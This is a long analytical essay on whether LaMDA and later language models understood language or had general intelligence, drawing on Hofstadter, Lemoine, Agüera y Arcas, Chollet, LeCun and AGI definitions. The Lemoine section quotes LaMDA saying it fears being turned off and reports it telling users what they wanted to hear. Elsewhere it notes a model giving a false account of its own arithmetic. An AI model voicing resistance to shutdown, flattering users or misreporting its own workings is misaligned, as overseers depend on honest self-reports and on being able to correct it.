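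His explanation accounts better for the reply about Crete, but it also weakens his own evidence. If training rewards replies that sound right, a correct reply may result from that reward as much as the one about Crete did. Marcus asked him for access to LaMDA to test it himself, but Google had not allowed it by the time Marcus published his response.

### Nonsense questions

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did run a test, though on GPT-3, and described it in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist* the same month. He and a colleague, David Bender, asked the model absurd questions, and it answered them as if they were sensible. According to its answers, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, a violin breaks into four parts if a jelly bean is dropped on it, and Egypt was transported across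 the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017.

Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea about what it was saying. He thought most people missed this because they asked it questions whose answers were already in published text.

These answers are worse than ordinary mistakes. Someone can get the date of a battle wrong and still know what a battle is, but someone who knew what a fried egg is probably wouldn't say what it eats for breakfast. If GPT-3 could not have answered differently, Hofstadter's conclusion would be reasonable.

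GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions at least some of the time if it was told how. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, people told GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". It then rejected many absurd questions and answered many normal ones. One commenter noted that Hofstadter's questions seemed to come from a single session. A language model continues the text it is given, so once that text contains a serious answer to one silly question, another serious answer becomes more likely.

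The repeat tests had mixed results. In one, GPT-3 gave the reply meant for nonsense questions to a sensible question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, as if it couldn't tell a meaningless question from one it couldn't answer. Another person repeated the questions with settings that made the model choose among more candidate answers, and got better results.

A commenter who defended Hofstadter pointed out that the warning makes the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should start out nearly certain that a question makes sense. The commenter's guess was a 1 in 10,000 chance of nonsense without a warning and 1 in 3 with one. By Bayes' rule,

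odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely those words are in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, which is odds of 4 to 1, a model that has had the warning needs evidence of strength 8. Without the warning it needs about 40,000. Merely noticing that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom occur together might supply the 8. To reach 40,000, a model would probably have to know something about presidents and numbers.

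This is a good defence, and it changes what the test measures. GPT-3 had enough information to identify the question about eggs as odd, but not enough to override its default of treating questions as sensible. This shows some understanding, but not much. Commenters later reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions correctly without a warning, although by then the questions had been public for months.

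One of Hofstadter's supposedly nonsensical questions made sense. He had asked GPT-3 for the record for walking across the English Channel, and a commenter recalled that an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. GPT-3's answer of 18 hours and 33 minutes was still made up.

A fluent false answer therefore counts against understanding to the extent that the model repeats it when the question is changed. If a short instruction removes the mistake, the model had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, which is a failure of reliability. If the mistake comes back in every wording, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the knowledge. According to The Week's *Is it possible for AI to achieve sentience?*, Agüera y Arcas had himself conceded that language models were "not yet reliable conversationalists". LaMDA also gave a fluent false answer when it claimed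 that its odd story about a beaver had suffered in translation, but the user moved on, so we can't tell which kind of failure it was.

### Defining a concept and using it

A correct explanation needs the same scrutiny. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that people accept an explanation as proof of understanding because humans misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define haiku wrongly and also write bad ones. So a teacher who hears the right definition can safely assume that the student understands haiku.

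They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept, but the definition does not cover machines. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

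Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They misjudged whether an example fitted about 27% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

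This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that a good explanation is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person. The size of the difference is less certain. The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can define the sunk cost fallacy without spotting it in a story. Some of the labels were matters of judgement, such as whether a post on Reddit showed a psychological bias. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

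The results are also consistent with the models having some grasp of the concepts, since they did much better than chance at recognising examples and could produce one in most cases. But a tester who had asked only for definitions would have thought the models nearly perfect. Nobody published an equivalent test of LaMDA for jokes, in which the model would have to explain a joke and then make a small change that ruins it.

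Research on the internal workings of models gives evidence both for and against understanding. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate fact that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only matches surface patterns.

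In the same study, the model also gave a false explanation. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Its answer was right, and the explanation was a correct account of how people add, but inside the network one group of components had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

### Lemoine and the claim of sentience

People drew three conclusions from conversations like these. The first is that the model understands some of what it writes. The second is that it is generally intelligent, which takes far more than understanding a few stories, and which Agüera y Arcas only later came close to claiming. The third is that it is sentient, meaning that it has feelings and experiences. Someone can accept any of these without the others, since a dog, for example, is presumably sentient but can't explain a joke.

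Agüera y Arcas wrote in his essay that we can test whether another being understands a concept, but that it is unclear how we could test whether its feelings are real. The tester in the glasses story knows the right answer, but someone who asks LaMDA about its feelings has no known answer to check the reply against. The tuning also favoured sensible, specific and interesting replies whether or not they were true.

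Blake Lemoine went further and concluded that LaMDA was sentient. According to Tiku's (2022) *Washington Post* report, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, he began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language, and noticed that it talked about its rights. When he said that a butler differs from a slave because a butler gets paid, LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. He took this for self-awareness about its needs. Lemoine, who was also an ordained priest, told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

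In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document containing his interview with LaMDA. Its most quoted passage was LaMDA's reply that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me". Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules, and he went public.

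A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the company's ethicists and technologists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it", without saying what that evidence was. He also told Axios that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that he knew of nobody else who had made such claims (*Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims*, 2022). Google said it dismissed Lemoine in July because he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, Dawn reported in *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

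The interview is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Lemoine and a colleague edited it. Lemoine explained in the internal document that they had combined nine conversations, four of his own and five of his colleague's. They edited some of their prompts, cut tangents and changed the order of some exchanges. Where they had told LaMDA to "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined its replies into one. In the note published with the public version, Lemoine (2022) mentioned the combined sessions and the edited prompts but not the changed order or the joined replies. He was open with his colleagues about the editing and gave them links to the full transcripts.

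The questions were a bigger problem than the editing. Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA answered, "Absolutely." A system of the same kind had answered questions as if it were Mount Everest after a single line of introduction. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it told her what she wanted to hear. He was probably right, and the same explanation applies to the answers LaMDA gave him.

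*Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) summarises the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's general hypothesis that a language model may act as a mirror of the person talking to it. The model may answer the same questions very differently depending on what came before them, and the conversation may reveal more about the person than about the model.

LaMDA's statements about itself also conflict with each other and with what its makers knew about it. It said that time with friends and family made it happy, though it had neither. It said it grew lonely after days without talking to anyone, but soon afterwards said it had never experienced loneliness as a human does. These conflicts discredit the only evidence Lemoine had offered, which was what LaMDA said about itself, but they don't prove that LaMDA felt nothing, since people also describe their inner lives badly.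 Lemoine conceded in his own document that LaMDA's personas varied from one conversation to the next, and asked whether each would have to be judged separately.

### Hinton and Hofstadter change their minds

In an interview excerpt that CEOInterviews published as *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Geoffrey Hinton says that explaining why a joke is funny "had always been a criterion for me" of whether a model really understands. He then saw chatbots at Google do this before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* identifies the model as PaLM, whose explanations of new jokes Google published in 2022.

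To Hinton's credit, he didn't change his criterion when a machine met it. But the criterion works for people, and the later results on definitions give reason to doubt that it works equally well for models. Jokes were also only part of what alarmed him. He had realised that copies of a neural network can share what they learn far faster than people can, which doesn't depend on whether any one copy understands a joke. According to the University of Toronto, he later went further, suggesting at the end of a 2023 lecture that chatbots may even be capable of subjective experience.

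Hofstadter's change was more surprising because it came only a year after his fried-eggs example. In 2022 he had written that a machine that knew itself as people do was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to it. In a June 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & AI Risk*, he said that with ChatGPT and GPT-4 it felt as if there was something "that merits the word 'I'". He thought such systems might very soon be more intelligent than people, perhaps in five years, perhaps in twenty, which terrified him.

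Hofstadter gave as his reason a series of achievements rather than a single decisive test. He said that supposedly unreachable goals, from chess and Go to translation and poetry, had been reached one after another, and that core beliefs of his had collapsed as this happened. One of those beliefs concerned how the networks are designed. He had long argued that a self arises from loops in which a system perceives and responds to itself. In a language model, signals pass through the layers in one direction only, and he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of that. People who discussed the interview pointed out that the model does have a kind of loop, because it reads each word it has produced before it produces the next. This loop is narrow, more like rereading one's own notes than like the constant exchange of signals between parts of a brain.

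Hofstadter feared the systems but did not admire them. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity" after a reader sent him a text that a model had written in his voice. He also still distrusted what they write about themselves. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a later letter from Hofstadter to someone who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter replied that he had received dozens of similar messages, and that the chatbots' writing in them was glib and empty and sounded like the thousands of stories about conscious robots that the models had absorbed.

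He enclosed with the letter a piece he had written, based on a passage in his 1997 book, to show what he would accept as a sign of real thinking in a machine. He noted that it was already in the training data of every model his correspondent was using.

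## The argument that no qualitative jump remained

Hofstadter changed his mind after watching machines reach one supposedly unreachable goal after another. Agüera y Arcas changed his after a much shorter list of weak performances, mostly by one chatbot, and drew a more definite conclusion. He hasn't published the argument as a list of steps, but his remarks to the Poggio Lab amount to this:

1. Meena and LaMDA could do several open-ended tasks in a minimal form, such as writing a short function, analysing a poem and explaining a joke.
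2. Nothing in their design was specific to those tasks.
3. Researchers had thought that such tasks needed general intelligence.
4. Doing such a task minimally and doing it well differ only in degree.
5. So more scale and some tweaking would be enough to reach general intelligence.

The published record supports the first step fairly well for LaMDA and code, only indirectly for jokes and poems, and poorly for Meena.

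The second step is mostly right. Agüera y Arcas says that he and nearly everyone else had expected general intelligence to need some special structure, which he calls "pixie dust", and that the Transformer has none. He thinks it is just well suited to training on many processors at once, and that very large networks of other kinds work in much the same way. LaMDA's developers did include programming pages in its training data, and they rewarded wit, but they used one network for everything, with no separate component for code or jokes.

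That matters for the third step. A program built for one task may succeed by a method that works for nothing else. When one mechanism does many tasks that nobody designed it for, a general ability is a more natural explanation. Agüera y Arcas can then say that LaMDA already had a weak form of general intelligence that only needed strengthening.

But a difference of degree is not enough to support the conclusion. A jogger's speed differs from a cheetah's only in degree, and no amount of training will get the jogger to 100 kilometres an hour. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise, that scale would eventually close the gap. "Tweaking" must also exclude some changes, because if it covers anything that engineers might add later, no result could prove the conclusion wrong.

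### Shazeer's forecast from Meena

Noam Shazeer, who worked on Meena with De Freitas at Google, had already made a large forecast from a weak chatbot. He predicted in an internal memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and generate trillions of dollars in revenue, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* (2024). For comparison, Google's parent company took in about $183 billion in 2020. The memo isn't public, and the article summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that relied on people familiar with the memo.

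This forecast concerned usefulness and money, so it could come true without any chatbot being generally intelligent. Shazeer's reasons for optimism are better documented than the memo and closer to the argument that no qualitative jump remained. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that predicting the next word is "AI complete", meaning that a system would have to solve all the other problems of AI to do it really well.

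That is true of an ideal predictor, but LaMDA was far from ideal. Whether to expect progress from real models depends on what happens as they grow. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, the slides of a talk to chip designers, Shazeer (2025) repeated a comparison he had made in 2018. He had trained Transformers on Wikipedia without its article on Abraham Lincoln, then had them generate text from its title.

A model with 33 million parameters generated text describing Abraham Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist" and a professor at the University of Michigan. A model with 5 billion parameters produced a proper encyclopedia entry that correctly described him as a lawyer and politician who became president in March 1861 and was assassinated in April 1865. But the entry also gave his birthplace as Newark, New Jersey, listed him as the 19th president instead of the 16th, and dated his death a month before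 the assassination.

The 2018 slides then worked out the price of going further. Training takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a billion parameters and a billion tokens need 6 × 10^18 operations, about a day's work for the single Google chip in Shazeer's example. A hundred times as many of each needs 10,000 times the computation. He concluded that Google should build a supercomputer, about a thousand times faster than the chip, which could finish the job in a week. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, was about the size he had in mind. In 2025 he followed the old slides with a new one that read "I Told You So".

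He had good grounds for it because he compared a small model with a large one, which shows how output changes with size, whereas a few good conversations with one model don't. His evidence was otherwise no more systematic than Agüera y Arcas's, since the slides describe the samples as "mildly cherry-picked" and they all start from one title.

The same slides contain a warning about relying on scale. Shazeer lists the gains from computation, parameters and training examples as "Logarithmic?", with the question mark. If they are logarithmic, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying these inputs by the same factor, say ten. Even if scale alone could produce the remaining improvements, it might then cost more than anyone could pay.

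Many people at Google saw what these two men saw. Shazeer told the venture capital firm a16z that the chatbot became an "internal viral sensation" at Google once it ran on giant models.

### From "more scale" to "already here"

By October 2023, Agüera y Arcas no longer thought general intelligence lay in the future. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, he and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved its most important parts. They granted that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but regarded these as flaws in a general intelligence that already existed.

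The essay describes the models as general in their topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input, and "instructability". LaMDA had most of these to some degree, although it worked only with text. The essay particularly emphasizes instructability, the ability to take on a task described in the prompt. One example is the made-up word "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model that can work from such a definition isn't limited to the tasks its designers had in mind.

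Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. Earlier machines, such as the Differential Analyzer, did one kind of calculation. ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them and choose between them, so people could program it to do any kind. Its electronic memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers. Today's computers are vastly faster, more reliable and easier to use, but they didn't need another breakthrough in generality.

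The comparison is the clearest form of the "no qualitative jump" claim, but the generality of computers rests on a mathematical proof. Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. There is no comparable proof that a model which explains an easy pun will explain a subtle joke once it has more parameters.

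The essay makes a similar-sounding claim, that a neural network can learn to approximate any function a computer can compute. The underlying mathematics guarantees only that a suitable network exists; training may not find it. The guarantee also holds for networks built decades before LaMDA, which nobody considers generally intelligent. John Gabrieli Buchet, who interviewed Agüera y Arcas for the Poggio Lab, made the same point about the methods of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which could also approximate any function in principle but could not necessarily learn it in practice. Agüera y Arcas agreed.

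The essay also makes two claims that are in tension. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the work of Schaeffer and colleagues on scoring to argue that general intelligence is continuous, a case of "more is more" rather than "more is different". But they also say there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. These claims can both be true if the break lies between systems built for set tasks and systems that a user can instruct, with gradual improvement after that. On that reading, the best evidence that LaMDA was past the break is its use of newly defined terms, but hardly any examples of this are public.

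Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He writes in the opening that few mainstream authors claim AI is "real" intelligence, and then, "I do." In *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Crockett (2025) for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he explained why better prediction should bring understanding. A child can memorise the products of one-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. A system without enough space to store all the answers must find a method of multiplying to reproduce them.

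This is a reason to expect scale to produce more than a larger store of phrases. But we can't predict from it when a network will learn the method. LaMDA had learned to predict text well and still got a simple subtraction badly wrong.

In the same interview he defines intelligence by its function, as modelling the world, oneself and others in order to predict them and persist. Every living thing is intelligent by that definition, and he told the Poggio Lab that it makes little sense to deny intelligence to mushrooms or bacteria. If nearly all differences in intelligence are differences of degree, it is easy to accept that the step from minimal to full performance is one too. But the claim is then much less informative, because a bacterium and a physicist would also differ only in degree, and the scaling and tweaking between them took more than three billion years.

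### Whether the tasks needed general intelligence

People have been wrong before about which tasks need general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

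When a machine does something thought to require general intelligence, it may have general intelligence, or the task may not require it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *How Do We Know How Smart AI Systems Are?* (2023) that tests made for people rest on assumptions that can fail for machines. For example, a model may have seen the questions in training or found a shortcut that a person would never use.

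Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied more bluntly to the *Noema* essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), calling the essay an "epic act of goal-post shifting". They pointed out that GPT-4's exam results were hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams it had trained on. They also denied that usefulness for unplanned tasks amounts to general intelligence. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and others later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency, but that doesn't make the chips intelligent.

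Agüera y Arcas has a good answer to the chess example. Deep Blue's designers built it for chess, so it fails the second step of his argument, but LaMDA doesn't. The graphics chip also differs from LaMDA because it needs a new program for each new use, while LaMDA could take on a new task from a sentence of ordinary English. It is also hard to think of one narrow trick, except perhaps text prediction itself, that covers code, jokes and newly defined words.

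The doubt about tests is harder to answer, partly because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig share it. They write that a person who passes a law exam probably has many related skills, that a model which passes may not, and that the models of 2023 weren't qualified lawyers. The same caution must apply to a model that explains a joke. Mancoridis and colleagues later found such a gap in models between defining a concept and using it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig propose better tests, with tasks the model hasn't seen. Agüera y Arcas's conversations with LaMDA can't serve as such a test because he published only a selection of them.

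He also thinks sceptics hold models to a double standard. He told Crockett about a public debate in Seattle where Mitchell said language models lack common sense. He read her three or four of the questions that models supposedly failed for this reason, and she got one wrong. He added that he would have done no better. One mistake doesn't show that a person lacks common sense, so it can't show that a model does. He told the Poggio Lab that one has to look at "a distribution of those problems".

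He is right about that, but a few remembered successes, with no count of the failures, aren't a distribution either.

His experience with LaMDA refuted his earlier theory that writing poetry or code was far beyond anything a classifier could do. But it left open whether LaMDA had general intelligence or whether those tasks need less of it than he had supposed.

### Whether more skill is more intelligence

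Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), published a month before Google announced LaMDA, argues against the inference from minimal to full performance. It lists as a fallacy the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

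Agüera y Arcas uses nearly the same image. In a passage that Crockett quotes from the book, he recalls that before 2021 it seemed naïve to expect reasoning from bigger predictors, like hoping to "reach the moon by climbing a tall enough tree". He thinks the tree turned out to be tall enough. The image doesn't settle the question for either side, because the monkey gets closer to the Moon with every branch but can't tell from its progress where the tree stops. Similarly, nobody knew in 2021 where the returns from scale would stop.

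François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, questioned whether skill is the right thing to measure at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Stripped of most of its detail, his formula for one task is

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and he averages this over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are whatever knowledge its makers or its evolution built in, and experience is what it has learned from. Developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough priors and experience, and the ratio need not rise at all.

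Suppose a person learns a card game in twenty hands and a program needs twenty million to play equally well. On Chollet's definition, the person is far more intelligent. LaMDA looks poor by this measure. It processed the equivalent of more than 200 billion words in training. A child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text.

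If Chollet is right, a bigger LaMDA might get better at writing functions and explaining jokes without becoming more intelligent. The comparison with a child is rough, though, because a child inherits a great deal from evolution before its first word, and nobody knows how to express that in tokens.

Agüera y Arcas can reply that LaMDA acquired skills efficiently within a conversation, since it could apply a new term after a one-sentence definition. Chollet answers that the model may only be retrieving and combining procedures it had already stored. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test for more than that. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old ones helps little.

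For years, scaling up language models barely improved their scores on the puzzles. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, and 88% when it could use far more computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and called this a "qualitative shift" from earlier language models. He didn't think o3 was generally intelligent yet, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

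Chollet thinks that a qualitative jump remained after LaMDA, and that training bigger models on more text had not produced it. Agüera y Arcas could reply that o3 was still a language model writing one token at a time, and that its extra training in reasoning was a tweak. Both could accept the same scores. But a rise from 0% to 5% over four years, while models grew rapidly, counts against the part of Agüera y Arcas's forecast that concerned scale alone.

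### Memory, planning and models of the world

Other critics accept that language models are improving but deny that further improvement of the same kind will lead to general intelligence. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning responded to the Lemoine affair with *AI and the Limits of Language*. They argued that most human knowledge isn't verbal, so a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, however long it trained.

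LeCun described an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has a world model W, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state s and an action a, and a cost C, which measures how bad a state is. To plan, the system searches for the actions a_1, …, a_n that

minimise Σ_t C(s_t), where s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_{t+1})

A robot about to pour coffee would try out various movements in its world model and choose one that doesn't spill it. LaMDA had no such model. It compared several candidate replies before choosing one, but it ranked them by the quality of the conversation, not by what would happen next.

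LeCun also gave an example of something he thought models could never learn from text. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that if you push a table, an object lying on it moves too. He said this is so obvious that no text explains it, and that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. Later GPT models answered correctly when asked what happens to the object, though one example can't settle whether they had a world model in LeCun's sense.

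A further argument of his concerns long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and no later token can bring it back, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, the formula gives 37% for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are never corrected, which is doubtful because a model can notice a wrong step and fix it. A model could hardly have found the new 3SUM algorithm of 2026 without correcting its own errors.

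Marcus and Davis made a similar case in 2023. They wrote that true general intelligence might depend on keeping a detailed model of the world up to date and planning with it, and that language models were weak at both. They also observed that nobody can know which parts of general intelligence matter most until someone has built it. That objection doesn't depend on what the models of 2023 could do, so it has held up better than their examples, such as five-digit multiplication.

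Agüera y Arcas thinks that anyone who says language models have no world model is "in denial". He told the Poggio Lab that text contains the necessary information about space and objects, but so inefficiently that a model needs vast amounts of it. Video would help, and crawling around like a baby would help more. He also rejects the idea that Transformers have no internal state. Every token a model writes goes back into its context window, the text it can take into account, so its earlier output is always available to it. AI agents extend this by keeping notes in files, as someone with a bad memory might use a notebook.

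In the same interview, however, he said that the idea of "just growing transformers" to solve every problem is "definitely not the case". His example was long-term memory, which some researchers had hoped a long enough context window would provide. Windows now hold about as much text as *The Lord of the Rings*, and he says it has become clear that this isn't the same as long-term memory. Models get worse as the window fills because they don't forget. If a user changes plans halfway through, the old plan stays in the window. He also suspects that a limitation in the architecture makes it hard for current models to build new behaviours out of old ones.

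This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rest was "a matter of more scale and a matter of tweaking". By his own account, more scale has not produced long-term memory, so memory would have to count as tweaking. But it seems to require more than that, since he hopes to get ideas for such problems by finding out how the hippocampus works, which neuroscientists don't yet fully know.

The two remarks fit together better if long-term memory is an improvement still to come, like a bigger memory for ENIAC, and not a requirement for general intelligence. He said in the same interview that he finds it "extremely confusing" when people deny that today's models have general intelligence. If they already have it, long-term memory can't be a requirement. The case of Henry Molaison gives this some support. An operation in 1953 left him almost unable to form new lasting memories, but few people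 would say that he had lost his general intelligence, and he later scored 112 on an IQ test, where the average is 100.

But Molaison couldn't have learned a new profession. Given the 2026 remark, the conclusion about LaMDA holds only if general intelligence doesn't require learning anything that takes longer than a conversation.

### Where people draw the line

Agüera y Arcas spoke of the distance from LaMDA to "what I would consider general intelligence", so his claim depends on his own definition. Under the definition in the *Noema* essay, a system must be competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the results can be measured.

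The last condition is odd, given what had impressed him. He told the Poggio Lab that tasks like writing poetry had seemed so far off partly because they have no well-defined metric. A good reading of a poem has no agreed score, so it doesn't count under the definition he later adopted.

Others have since drawn the line elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a scoring system in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that general intelligence is already here, as Johnson describes in an article for the university. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which asked about a much stricter milestone. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting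 events.)

| Who drew the line | What a system has to do | Which systems had done it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Be competent at nearly any measurable task in language | ChatGPT and its rivals, by 2023 |
| Marcus | Be as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person | None, as of 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | None, as of 2025 |
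| Chen and colleagues | Show the breadth and depth of an individual human | The leading models of early 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | None, as of 2026 |

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, took their ten areas from a psychological theory of human abilities and gave each of them 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Agüera y Arcas treats that gap as an improvement still to come, but on this scale a model that was perfect in every other area would score only 90%. The equal weights are arbitrary, but they don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, since it has to match the adult in every area to do so.

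Chen and his colleagues compare models with individual people, none of whom can do everything. They say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, universal mastery, a humanlike brain or superhuman ability. They divide the evidence for it into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the middle is gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. They place current models in the middle tier, but LaMDA would have reached the lowest at best.

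Their comparison makes it easy to excuse a model's gaps one at a time. Johnson reports that they cite Stephen Hawking to show that intelligence doesn't need a body that moves, and human false memories to show that it is compatible with errors. Both points are fair, but Hawking kept learning physics for decades. A person who lacks one ability usually has the others, whereas a model may lack several at once. Finding a different person who lacks each ability doesn't show that anyone could be intelligent while lacking all of them.

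Agüera y Arcas told Crockett in December 2025 that proving unproved conjectures would be a meaningful test for a model, though he thought it set the bar for intelligence too high because most people would fail. Models passed that test in 2026. Few people would now say that the later models lack problem-solving ability, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about reliability, memory and learning on the job.

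The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires all of these. Its panel answered in April and May 2026, assuming that the milestone will come this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Someone could accept these dates and still agree with Agüera y Arcas that general intelligence arrived years ago. The dates are also later because the milestone covers "every" occupation, so it isn't met until AI overtakes professionals in the hardest one for AI, even if it overtakes most professionals decades earlier.

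## What was added between LaMDA and the models of 2026

Developers have made five large changes to language models since LaMDA. Whether these changes support the forecast that only scale and tweaking remained depends on how one classifies them. Agüera y Arcas didn't define tweaking, and the word shouldn't cover everything engineers did later. A reasonable rule is to count a change as scale if it provides more of what LaMDA already had, as tweaking if it brings out abilities that pre-training had already produced, and as a new ingredient if it lets a model learn from something LaMDA never learned from. LaMDA had a small version of four of the five changes.

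| Addition | LaMDA's version |
| --- | --- |
| More computation and text | 137 billion parameters, about 0.77 trillion tokens processed |
| Tuning on instructions and preferences | Crowdworkers' yes-or-no ratings of its replies |
| Training by reinforcement on checkable problems | None |
| Tools and agents | A search system, a calculator and a translator |
| Longer contexts and external memory | The conversation in progress |

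### More computation and text

By later standards, LaMDA was too large for the amount of text it processed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

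The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts LaMDA's pre-training at about 6.3 × 10^23 operations. With the same computation and 20 tokens per parameter, Google could have trained a network about half LaMDA's size (73 billion parameters) on nearly twice as much text (1.45 trillion tokens), which its dataset was large enough to supply.

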